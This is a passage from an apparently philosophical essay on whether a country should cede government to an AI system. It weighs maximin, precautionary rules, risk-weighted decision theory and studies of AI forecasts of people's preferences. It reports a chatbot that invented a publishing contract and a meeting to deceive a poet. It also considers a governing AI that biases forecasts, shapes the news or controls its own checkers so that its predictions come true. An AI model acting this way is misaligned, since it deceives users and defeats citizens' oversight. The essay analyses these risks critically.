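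Aspirants are also easy to mislead, since they depend on others to tell them how they are doing. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, in southern China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. The chatbot had invented the contract, the agent and the meeting. The guard printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

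The guard found out because what the chatbot had told him didn't match the outside world, and he could complain to a company. A citizen who had ceded control might be unable to check the AI's claims in this way and have no one to complain to. Ji thinks we should judge AI systems by whether they protect people's ability to form, test, revise and contest their own futures. He adds that this matters most for disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted guides and less room for mistakes. Some forms of broad delegation could meet this standard, but it is hard to see how ceding control could, because it ends people's power to contest the arrangement.

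### Binding other people

Even a sincere commitment gives a reason only to the person who makes it. If a woman commits herself to motherhood, her sister does not gain a reason to have a child. Similarly, a citizen who commits herself to life under AI gives her neighbour no reason to live that way. In Chang's terms, her choice might transform her, but the plan would transform him through an event he did not choose. The right Akhlaghi defends, to discover who one will become, is likewise a right to remake only oneself.

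A supporter of the plan could rightly object that refusal binds people too, because a majority that votes no prevents others from living under AI government. But this is less serious than a vote to cede control, because people who lose when the majority refuses can still delegate their own affairs to AI and campaign for another referendum, while those who lose when the majority accepts can do nothing further.

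People sometimes make commitments that bind others. Parents raise children in a religion, and the founders of a state write a constitution for people not yet born. We accept this partly because the children can leave the religion when they grow up and later generations can amend the constitution. A country could commit itself to government by AI on similar terms, if its citizens agreed and their children kept the power to end it.

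## Precautionary and worst-case rules

A government can't give its citizens a reason to live under AI by committing itself to ceding control. If it also distrusts every estimate of how that would turn out, it might settle for ruling out the worst outcome. Worst-case rules look promising for transformative choices because they need less information than the expected-utility rule.

### Maximin

The best-known of these rules is maximin, short for "maximise the minimum". The chooser finds the worst possible outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She has to be able to rank the outcomes from best to worst, but she doesn't need probabilities or exact utilities.

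Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 in the good case and 6 in the bad case, while another yields 15 and 5. Maximin requires choosing the first option, which is 8 worse in the good case and only 1 better in the bad case, even if the bad case has only a 1 per cent chance.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore restricts maximin to choices that meet certain conditions:

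- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- All the outcomes she considers are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum must be acceptable. Gardiner gives the example of home insurance, where a household will hardly miss the premium but could not accept losing the house.

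### The case against ceding control

Suppose a country rates its possible futures on a scale that goes down to −100. If it keeps governing itself, the worst it expects is slow courts, wasteful budgets and deaths that better medicine would have prevented, which it rates at −20. If it cedes control, the AI system might rule brutally and be impossible to remove, which the country rates at −100.

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
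|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 10 | −20 |
| Ceding control | 60 | −100 |

Maximin tells the country to refuse, and the possible gain of 60 makes no difference.

Most of Gardiner's conditions seem to hold here. Nobody has lived under such a system, so any estimates of the probabilities are poor. Permanent brutal rule is unacceptable, and it isn't far-fetched, since a company could cause it by rewriting the system after the handover.

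The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person in a well-run country might regard better services as a pleasant extra, but a cancer patient would not see a possible cure that way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this reading, the patient can badly want the cure and still think that it couldn't make up for permanent tyranny over everyone. But she has to reach that moral judgement before she applies maximin, and a utilitarian might reject it.

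McKinnon makes a moral argument for precaution against climate catastrophe that also bears on AI. She holds that we should not impose conditions on future generations that we ourselves could not agree to and that would undermine the possibility of justice. People born under a brutal AI government would be in roughly this position, because they would have no independent court to appeal to. However, McKinnon weighs catastrophe against money spent on unnecessary precautions. Needless caution about AI could do much more harm than that, because if a country refused a good AI system, people might die of diseases it could have cured.

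Bognar objects that maximin is unnecessary even where Gardiner's conditions hold, because someone without reliable probabilities can treat every outcome as equally likely and maximise expected utility. In the table, the expected utility of self-government is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 and that of ceding control is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−100) = −20, so the country should still refuse. But no evidence supports the equal probabilities, and they depend on how the country divides up the outcomes. If it counted brutal rule and neglectful rule as two separate bad outcomes, the chance of a bad result would rise from a half to two-thirds.

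### What could go wrong under self-government?

A self-governing country might develop a weapon or an engineered virus that it could not control, but the table includes no outcome of self-government much worse than the present. Suppose the country therefore adds human extinction to the possible outcomes of self-government and rates it at −100. It now rates a brutal AI government that keeps such technology in check at −90, because people would at least be alive.

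| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 10 | −100 |
| Ceding control | 60 | −90 |

Under maximin, the country should now cede control, although nobody has learned anything reassuring about the AI system. Someone could also lower the rating of self-government because they think human rule risks moral disaster. An opponent of ceding control could reply that the AI system might also cause extinction. Both options would then have a worst case of −100 and would tie under maximin, even if extinction were a thousand times more likely under one of them.

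Under Gardiner's conditions, the country in the second table could not use maximin to justify either ceding control or refusing to, because neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. His version of the rule therefore supports refusal only if people can already be confident that self-government won't end in catastrophe, which supporters of AI control deny.

People may be too confident that keeping the existing government is the safer choice. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, attributes much of the appeal of precaution to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than equal gains are liked. People notice what they might lose by changing and overlook what they lose by not changing. They also tend to think of nature as benign and of human intervention as the source of danger. Voters could similarly treat the existing government as safe and count only the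 AI system's failures as risks.

### Can caution forbid everything?

Maximin is one way to make the precautionary principle exact. The principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry", has official versions of differing strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

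Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because every course of action creates some risk, including doing nothing. The principle would forbid ceding control to AI, because the system might rule brutally, but it would also forbid refusing to cede control, because people might lose control of a dangerous technology. It would even forbid a five-year trial, because the trial might gradually become permanent.

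Defenders reply that Sunstein has chosen an implausible version of the precautionary principle. Randall points out that Sunstein's argument works only if any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and if the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Often these risks are unequal. For years, governments had no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, but restricting it would have been less dangerous than letting people breathe it in. Gardiner's conditions support a similar reply, because they limit precaution to realistic and unacceptable outcomes. According to Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility.

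This reply deals with trivial and fanciful risks, but it helps less with the AI plan if both options could realistically end in catastrophe. The country must then judge which catastrophe is more likely and which is worse, and it had turned to precaution to avoid those judgements.

A rule about the burden of proof may be more useful. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, says that the strong principle requires firms to research the dangers of their products before those products do harm, but does not require anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. Under such a rule, a company that wanted its AI to run the courts would have to show that this was safe. Voters would not have to prove it dangerous, but they would still have to decide how much evidence was enough. The rule also favours refusal until the evidence arrives, which could be a mistake in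 an emergency.

### Worst by whose values?

Even if the country could list every outcome, the people affected might rank them differently after living under the plan. Suppose the worst realistic result of ceding control is that the system keeps everyone healthy and comfortable but never lets them decide anything important. People today would find this intolerable. After thirty years, they might hardly mind it and might fear the quarrels and mistakes of self-government instead.

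| Values used | Self-government at its worst | AI control at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | −20 | −100 |
| Values after thirty years of AI control | −40 | −10 |

Under maximin, the country should refuse to cede control if it judges outcomes by its present values, but should cede control if it judges them by its later values. Maximin doesn't specify which values to use, so the country has to decide that before it can identify the worst outcome.

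A change of values can also be part of the outcome. Randell includes the possibility of acquiring values one now rejects among what she calls the existential risks of a transformative choice. For instance, a new teacher might come to care more about being accepted by jaded colleagues than about teaching well. She may now regard that as one of the worst ways her career could go, but she might be quite comfortable with it once she had changed. Many opponents of ceding control similarly fear that people would become content with it.

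A very cautious country could judge each option by the worst rating it receives from any set of values. The worst rating is −40 for self-government and −100 for AI control, so the country would refuse AI control. But this works only if −40 by later values is better than −100 by present ones. This rule, maximin, normally requires only a ranking by one set of values, but here it requires comparing ratings from two. Pettigrew's weighted sum requires still more, because the country must also know how much worse one rating is than the other.

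The cautious method also ranks each option by the rating of whichever self likes it least. The child-free person in the earlier example rates a child-free life at 8 and parenthood at 2, but as a parent she would rate them at 3 and 9. The lowest rating is 3 for a child-free life and 2 for parenthood, so under this method she should stay child-free, even though her later self would value parenthood more than her present self values either option.

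Perhaps the country should apply maximin only to outcomes that are terrible by both sets of values, such as extinction or lifelong agony. Then it would not have to decide whose values count, but it would ignore the loss of self-government whenever people would later accept it.

### Rules that count the benefits

Some worst-case rules take into account what people lose by being cautious. Under minimax regret, for example, the chooser's regret is the difference between an outcome and the best she could have achieved in the same circumstances. She picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

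Hansson's example is a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. The lake might also recover without treatment or die regardless. The harm to the animals is worth −5 and the death of the lake −12. Treatment could end at −17, with the lake dead and the animals harmed, while doing nothing can't end below −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. But if treatment would have worked, the outcome of doing nothing is 7 worse than that of treatment, while needless or useless treatment is only 5 worse than doing nothing. Treating the lake therefore minimizes the maximum regret. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes lost benefits into account.

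Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the better ones. For an option with two possible outcomes, it is:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight the chooser gives it. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant person uses a smaller weight, such as p². Suppose success as a musician is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.1, success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.99, and failure at either is worth 0. Music has a slightly higher expected utility than law, 1 compared with 0.99. If the person squares the probabilities, law is better, with a value of about 0.98 compared with 0.1 for music.

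The following table applies these rules to the trial of AI control, using the same invented values as before. The last column uses p² and a 0.4 chance that AI control turns out well.

| Option | Turns out well | Turns out badly | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Permanent plan | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 | −6.8 |
| Trial | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |

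Maximin rules out the trial because it might lose 1. Minimax regret and Buchak's rule both favour it, although the last column describes someone who is quite averse to risk. The trial beats refusal under expected utility if its chance of going well is above 10 per cent, and under Buchak's rule with p² if that chance is above about 32 per cent. For the permanent plan, the threshold rises from 50 to about 71 per cent.

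Buchak thinks that individuals can reasonably differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, but that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This seems fair to citizens who would have to live under a plan they did not choose, and to people not yet born. How cautious we are also matters more when a gamble can't be repeated. A country can cede control only once, so it can't expect wins and losses to even out the way someone who bets on hundreds of coin flips can.

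Buchak's rule needs utilities and probabilities, so a citizen who has neither cannot use it. Its caution comes from giving worse outcomes more weight, not from poor information. In a later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes this general policy from aversion to uncertain probabilities and argues that the policy is the better foundation for precaution. If a country was cautious only because its forecasts were poor, it could relax once they improved, but a country that gave worse outcomes more weight would still want good odds before ceding control.

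### Possibilities nobody has listed

These rules all assume that the chooser can list the possible outcomes. Someone who bought a refrigerator in 1935 could not have listed damage to the ozone layer among the risks, because scientists only worked out decades later that refrigerants could cause it. Decision theorists call this "unawareness" and call the discovery of new possibilities "awareness growth."

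In *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) connect Paul's problem with awareness growth. On this approach, a person facing a transformative choice may not know the value of a known outcome, and may also expect to discover outcomes she can't yet describe. Maximin then gives her little protection, since the worst outcome she can think of may not be the worst possible. She could add "something I haven't thought of" to each option's list of outcomes, but she could not rank these additions against each other.

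She may still be able to tell where surprises are likely. *Beyond Uncertainty*, an earlier book by Steele and Stefánsson, begins with the puzzle that people seem to learn which situations bring new discoveries, even though they can't control what they are unaware of and each discovery surprises them. Someone moving to a country she knows nothing about should expect more problems she can't name than if she were moving to the next street.

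Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, treat precaution as a rule of thumb for people who might face unpleasant surprises. *Climate Change*, a University of Queensland paper, explains their approach by noting that people cannot assign a probability to an event they are unaware of. But they can remember that past decisions went badly because of possibilities no one had considered, and infer that the next one may involve similar hazards.

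This supports caution about ceding control to AI, which would be further from past experience than most reforms. It also supports some caution about human control of new technologies. Surprises can also be good, as the discovery of penicillin was. The better argument for caution is the option value of keeping control, because people could still respond to surprises, good or bad.

Awareness growth also makes it harder to plan ahead. Before trying out an AI system, a government could promise to remove it if court errors doubled or if the system began to jail critics. But the government could not make a specific promise about a kind of failure nobody had imagined, or decide in advance how bad that failure would be. Citizens who later departed from the plan might be acting sensibly, because they would know of possibilities that the planners did not.

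The government can plan who will review the system, when, and with what powers. The five-year trial has an advantage here because it ends unless people renew it. If they notice a failure that no one had listed, they can let the trial end.

### Avoiding what cannot be undone

Precaution may not need a single formula. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule matches our intuitions about clear cases, and argues that several practices from navigation work better in combination. A captain in fog might slow down and post a lookout without asking which precaution is stronger. A country might similarly combine independent inspections with a modest rule against acting irreversibly when it can't list the main ways an option could go wrong and a reversible version would achieve most of the same good.

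Unlike maximin, this rule would allow a country to try AI control. What it permits also wouldn't change just because someone imagined a worse disaster under self-government. If an AI system could help contain an engineered virus, the country could use it and keep the power to dismiss it. The rule would fail only if there were no time for a reversible version or if dismissing the system would be disastrous. In either case, the country would have to compare the two dangers as well as it could.

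Sunstein could object that refusal is irreversible too, because patients who die while the country waits will never benefit from a later cure. This is true, and the rule should not treat waiting as harmless. But the rule would let hospitals start using AI immediately, as long as people could still dismiss it.

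## Whether AI forecasts can replace missing experience

Much of the case for caution rests on the citizen not knowing how she would value life under the AI plan. An AI system that had read her emails and diaries might offer to predict how she would rate her life after ten years under the plan. If she could trust the prediction, she could use it in the expected-utility rule, and the ignorance that worries Paul would matter much less.

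### How the tools work

Doctors already need predictions like this when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. Relatives usually say what she would have wanted, and they are wrong in about a third of cases. The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about imagined medical situations, and a program would predict the patient's choice from the answers of people of similar age, sex and background.

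In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggest using the patient's own words as well. A developer would take a language model trained on general text and train it further (fine-tune it) on her emails, social media posts, medical records and questionnaire answers, so that its output is more like what she would write. The developer could give her medical records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more often. Doctors would then ask the model which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how much say she would give her family.

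A simpler method leaves the model unchanged and puts information about the person, such as the transcript of a long interview, into its instructions. Researchers call models that imitate one person in either of these ways digital twins. Villiger considers adding a life event to such a twin. The twin would "become a parent", its values would shift accordingly, and the person could chat with the parent she might become. The platform Future You already lets people talk to simulated future selves, although its developers stress that they are not trying to predict anyone's future accurately. For the citizen, the equivalent would be a twin that had spent ten simulated years under AI government.

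### How well models predict individuals

The best results so far come from Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They have since rerun the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys and played economic games for money. The researchers then asked models to predict each participant's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American attitudes, without showing the models that participant's real answers.

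| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with age, sex, politics and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same information, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
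| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews clearly gave the model information about individuals that their demographics did not, and this helped it predict what else they would say. But it didn't improve predictions of how people would play the economic games, which involved real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 when people's own later choices served as the prediction.

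A widely quoted accuracy figure of 85 per cent comes from an earlier version of this study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, points out that the models were 85 per cent as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later, rather than matching 85 per cent of answers. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always choosing the most common answer would score about 75 per cent by the same measure in the current version (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

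Digital twins did much worse in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Each twin had access to one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers compared twins and humans on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, models given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

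The correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged 0.20, so the twins would account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. If people's ratings of life under AI government had a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10, a forecast with that correlation would reduce the citizen's uncertainty about her own rating from 2 points to about 1.96. Newer models might do better, but the novelty of the questions may also explain part of the gap between this study and Park's. If so, a forecast for the citizen could be even less accurate, because life under AI government is further from anything she has answered questions about.

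Private writing may also reveal less than one would expect. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users would. Giving the models a user's posts did not consistently make them more accurate, and they often gave middling scores to people with extreme personalities. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

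*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) addresses a question closer to the citizen's. Six recent models predicted how satisfied 93,901 people in 66 countries were with their lives, using facts about their circumstances and attitudes. All six correctly predicted that satisfaction rises with income, though they slightly overestimated how steeply. But within income groups, their predictions were 24 to 60 per cent less varied than people's real answers.

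Some of this shrinkage is expected. If a model can't distinguish between two people, its best guess is the same for both, even if one is miserable and the other delighted. The citizen might mistake "7 out of 10" for a fact about herself when it is the middle of a wide range. She needs the range as well, particularly if its lower end includes people who would find the plan unbearable.

Medical predictors are at an earlier stage. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues, some of whom had criticised the personalised predictor, describe a prototype they built from data on 1,811 Swiss survey participants. It was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, about as often as relatives are. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained a system to decide for them whether doctors should try to restart their hearts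 in five imagined situations, and they agreed with it 86.7 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the sample was tiny, a coin toss would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, and none of the participants had lived through the outcomes.

### Whose valuation is it?

Villiger argues that better models would not solve Paul's problem, because predicting anything from personal data also requires a generalisation. A system may have data showing that a childless woman watches baby videos every evening, but it can infer that she would value parenthood only if it has learned from other people's data that those who watch such videos usually value it. Her viewing habits only place her in a narrower reference class, so the forecast has the same problem that Moss raised about statistics on childbirth.

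The system could instead look for a pattern in the woman's own past. For example, she may always have ended up valuing the things she wrote about most warmly beforehand. But this pattern comes from holidays and jobs. If she cannot know in advance what parenthood would be worth to her, Villiger sees no reason why her enthusiasm should predict it.

According to Villiger, every forecast therefore draws either on other people's valuations of the new life or on the chooser's valuations of other things. Neither includes her own valuation of the new life. He also asks how she should decide if the two conflict.

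A person's choice is much easier to predict when she has made the same kind of choice before. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a paper on moral choices, reports that a simple statistical model fitted to 20 of a person's decisions predicted her other decisions with up to 82 per cent accuracy. Language models given the same examples hardly improved. The citizen has no such examples to offer, because she has never handed over all her important decisions.

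### Is accuracy enough?

One might answer Villiger that a forecast's origin doesn't matter if the forecast is right. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend medical predictors this way in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. In their example, Grandpa would not want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of recovering his full faculties, and it helps his family to know this even if they don't know why he feels that way. Earp and colleagues add that doctors often use effective treatments without fully understanding how they work.

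Villiger's dilemma would also rule out too much. To predict how a patient will respond to a drug she has never taken, a doctor combines other patients' responses with the patient's own blood tests. Neither source includes her response to the drug, but the prediction is still about her and can be right. If the sources conflict, the doctor can check which has been more accurate for similar patients. Likewise, Mary can know that she would be glad to enter the Mystery Closet even though all her evidence comes from other customers.

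This answer deals with Villiger's complaint about where forecasts come from, but it requires evidence that they are accurate. In Grandpa's case, a medical predictor is meant to recover a preference he had before he fell ill, and researchers can test the predictor by asking healthy people what they would want. But the citizen wants to know how she will value a life she has not yet led, and asking her today would only show what she expects. Earp and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with patients who recover, because illness may have transformed them so much that what they say afterwards does not confirm what they wanted before.

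### What could show that a forecast is accurate

In all these studies, people judged their present lives or imagined situations, or repeated their answers a couple of weeks later. None of the researchers followed people through a transformative experience. To test forecasts properly, researchers would have to record the forecasts before people became parents, lost their sight or entered a convent, and compare them with what those people said years later.

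Long-running surveys that return to the same people could make this possible. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. The model was three times as good as the best earlier methods at predicting both which event would come next in someone's life and when. Predicting that a woman will have a child is different from predicting how she will value being a mother, but researchers could test the second kind of forecast using surveys that also record life satisfaction. Other researchers have begun to predict changes in values. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes models that used one round of a values survey to predict the next in China and the United States, though only for groups.

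A good test would compare the model with simpler methods. If 70 per cent of new parents are happier after two years, a system that predicts every new parent will be happier is right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about the individual. A useful model would have to be more accurate than that, and more accurate than people's own predictions about themselves. It would also have to predict events that were not in its training data, since otherwise it might only be repeating that data.

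Passing these tests would show only that a system could forecast changes people had already been through. A pilot would come closer to testing forecasts about AI control. Researchers could record forecasts for a town's residents before the town adopted AI budgeting, then check them five years later. Accurate forecasts would be good evidence for the next town and some evidence about a national trial. But no one can test a forecast about permanent AI control until people are living under it. The citizen could still give weight to a forecaster with a long record of success, as she might trust an excellent doctor about a disease the doctor had never seen. How much weight the forecaster deserves depends on how closely the permanent plan resembles the changes it forecast correctly, and she was already struggling to judge that resemblance.

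A correct forecast of her rating would also be an incomplete guide to the outcome's value for her. Villiger notes that people understand words such as "rather liked" differently, that the steps on a seven-point scale may not be equal, and that how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value. The citizen might learn that she would like life under the plan and still object to losing the power to govern herself. Putting her present and later utilities on a common scale, as Pettigrew's method requires, would be harder still.

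### Perfect forecasts and two sets of values

Even if the citizen had a perfect forecast of her later utilities, and so knew exactly how her present and later selves disagreed, her choice under Pettigrew's method would still depend on how much weight she gave her present self. Villiger concludes that AI cannot settle what that weight should be, because this is a question about what she ought to do and not about what will happen.

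She might hope that talking to a simulation of her later self would help her identify with that person. Villiger objects that the simulation has not lived the life it describes, and doubts that it would be more useful than talking to a real parent who used to be much like her. The citizen has no such person to talk to, and a simulation that spoke warmly and in her own phrasing might lead her to trust its guesses too much.

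### A forecaster with something to gain

Villiger's argument assumes that AI systems have no biases. This is reasonable when asking what AI could do in principle, but the citizen can't assume it if the system that forecasts her future would also govern her, or if the same company built the forecasting and governing systems. In either case, the forecast could be biased towards ceding control, so she would want an independent forecast as well.

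She may be less careful with an AI. Sim and colleagues cite research by Candrian and Scherer suggesting that people facing possible losses are more willing to delegate to AI because they think it lacks self-interested motives. But a system without motives of its own can still give biased advice, because its maker can profit from a favourable forecast and can influence it by choosing the data or by rewarding the system when customers sign up.

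A small bias in the forecast could change the decision. In the earlier example of Pettigrew's method, the citizen gave her present self a quarter of the weight, and self-government beat delegation by 6.75 to 6.05. If a forecaster had raised her later self's expected utility for delegation by one point, from 7.4 to 8.4, delegation would have scored 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8.4 = 6.8 and won. She could hardly detect a one-point error, because nobody has lived under the plan. The forecaster could make such an error without lying, by basing its estimate on people who still use AI assistants and ignoring those who gave them up.

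The citizen could ask for forecasts from organisations with no stake in the decision, and require all forecasters to publish their past successes and failures. Opponents of the plan could commission forecasts too, although they may also have a stake, since judges and politicians would lose their jobs under it. Agreement between several forecasters would be less reassuring if they had all used the same model. The most persuasive forecast would go against its maker's interests, such as a company's system predicting that she would hate being governed by it.

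### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also become accurate by changing the person it describes. Sharadin points out in *Predicting and Preferring* (2023) that an inaccurate prediction can be corrected either by revising it or by changing the world to fit it. Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about people can affect them once they hear it. If an investment fund announces that its model expects a share to fall, other investors may sell, and the price drops. A forecast can also make itself wrong, since those investors may instead buy out of defiance and push the price up.

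Sharadin imagines a doctor whose computer model predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. When the patient says he prefers surgery, the doctor offers to show him gruesome pictures of operations that went wrong, because his answer lowers the model's accuracy score. No decent doctor would do this, but recommendation systems can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If a video service predicts that someone likes crime dramas, it will show her more of them. People tend to grow fonder of what they see often, so the prediction comes true partly because the service made it.

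Preference shaping is not always wrong, and Sharadin accepts that any predictor in use may change some preferences. A nervous new mother, for example, may cope better because her doctor tells her that she will. But Sharadin objects to changing patients' preferences as a means of making the predictor more accurate. Ordinary training rewards accuracy however a model achieves it, and Sharadin knew of no way to show that a given model had no incentive to achieve it by changing preferences. He concludes that ethics boards should block trials on patients until developers can show this.

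Researchers could at least measure how seeing a forecast affects people's ratings. Suppose a system predicts that residents will rate life under a five-year pilot at 8 out of 10, and researchers show the forecast to only half of the residents, chosen at random. If those residents later give an average rating of 7.8 and the rest give 6.5, seeing the forecast raised ratings by 1.3 points. The forecast looks almost perfect among the residents who saw it, but it was 1.5 points too high for the others.

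This experiment would miss any influence that reached both groups equally. An AI system that ran the town could make its forecast of 8 come true for everyone by improving the buses, or by filling the news with stories about worse towns. Later ratings alone would not show which it had done. Even if approval won through the news counts for something, it would not show that the system had known in advance what residents would value. To test for such knowledge, the town would have to get its forecasts from a separate organisation and hide them from the system that governed it. The town could insist on this during a pilot but not under the permanent plan, because the system would then control any organisation residents set up to check it.

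## Whether later approval counts when AI has shaped it

Suppose the country adopts the permanent plan and, ten years later, the citizen says she is glad it did. Whether her approval shows that the choice was right depends on what produced it. Her approval seems to be better evidence than any forecast, because she has now lived the life she is judging. But for those ten years the system has also chosen her news, and she has had no important decisions to make.

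### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide by predicting what they will be glad to have done. In *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that the next day she would be glad to have worked, and concluded that she should.

Harman then applies the same reasoning to parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf and could have a cochlear implant. If they decline it, Stevie will probably become a happy deaf adult, with interests and friendships strongly shaped by his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and be glad they declined. But if they choose the implant, they will love the hearing adult he becomes and be glad they chose it. The same reasoning supports both choices, so it must be flawed.

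Sometimes the mistake is obvious. A drug might make someone ruin her life and feel glad about it, or an explorer might be glad about a great discovery he has not made. Stevie's parents are neither drugged nor deceived. Harman suggests that their reasoning relies on a principle called Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably expects to have it later, expects it to be reasonable, and expects to be no worse at judging facts and values by then.

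Harman thinks the principle is appealing but false. According to *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015), she holds that people can reasonably prefer to have the traits that shaped them, even if those traits made their lives worse. Similarly, a woman who had a son at fourteen can reasonably be glad he exists, although waiting would have been wiser. Her gladness comes from loving him and is not evidence that fourteen was a good age to have a child.

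Howard adds that Harman had good reasons to work on the paper regardless of whether she would be glad the next day. Predicting her gladness helped her notice those reasons, but the gladness itself doesn't make it right to work on the paper. The citizen's approval of AI government could likewise be a sign that its courts are fair, but it isn't a reliable sign if she would approve whether or not they were fair.

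Howard's own example is an old French clown whose father broke his legs in childhood to make him walk comically, and who later blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but that would not have justified breaking his son's legs. Howard thinks predicted attitudes can help justify a choice only if we consider the attitudes people would have in every relevant future. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad of that too. In the earlier example of Pettigrew's weighted sum, the citizen would also approve either way, rating delegation 9 if she chose it and self-government 7 if she chose that. The comparison favours delegation, but her 9 could be like the clown's gratitude and fail to justify the choice.

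### Learning to like what remains

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it to fit the options she has left, like the fox in Aesop's fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Even if nobody manipulates her, a citizen who can no longer influence the budget may stop caring about it because caring is frustrating.

Adapting can also be wise. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has not deceived herself. One way to tell her from the fox is to restore the lost option. If someone brings the fox a ladder and he eats the grapes, he never really thought they were sour. If the runner's knee heals and she keeps swimming, her preference for swimming does not depend on being unable to run.

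A government could do something similar during a trial by offering to return some people's control over their decisions. If they were well informed and still declined, that would be better evidence than a satisfaction survey, though not conclusive, because they might be out of practice or afraid of making mistakes. Nobody could run this test under the permanent plan, because control could not be returned.

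### How far approval can tip the balance

Pettigrew's formula counts the later self's approval without asking where it came from. In the example, the citizen's present self rates delegation 2 and self-government 6. Let F be her later self's rating of delegation, and keep that self's rating of self-government at 7. With weight w on the present self, delegation wins when:

2w + F(1 − w) > 6w + 7(1 − w)

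When F is above 7, this simplifies to:

w < (F − 7)/(F − 3)

| Later rating of delegation (F) | Delegation wins if w is below |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 3/7 (about 0.43) |
| 15 | 2/3 |
| 43 | 0.9 |
| 403 | 0.99 |

As F rises without limit, the threshold approaches 1. Therefore, if a system could make people love it enough, their later approval would outweigh their present preferences unless those preferences had all the weight.

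Capping every utility at 10 prevents this by keeping the threshold from rising above 3/7. A citizen who gives her present self half the weight can then refuse, however much her later self would love the system. But if 10 stands for the best life a person can imagine, someone who has forgotten what self-government was like may reach it easily. A 10 also counts the same whether it comes from excellent hospitals or propaganda.

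The cap also doesn't protect the present self from influence before the vote. She prefers self-government by 4 points. If a campaign reduced that to 1 point, delegation would win whenever w was below 2/3, even with F still at 9. Raising F to 15 instead would produce the same threshold.

### "As judged by themselves"

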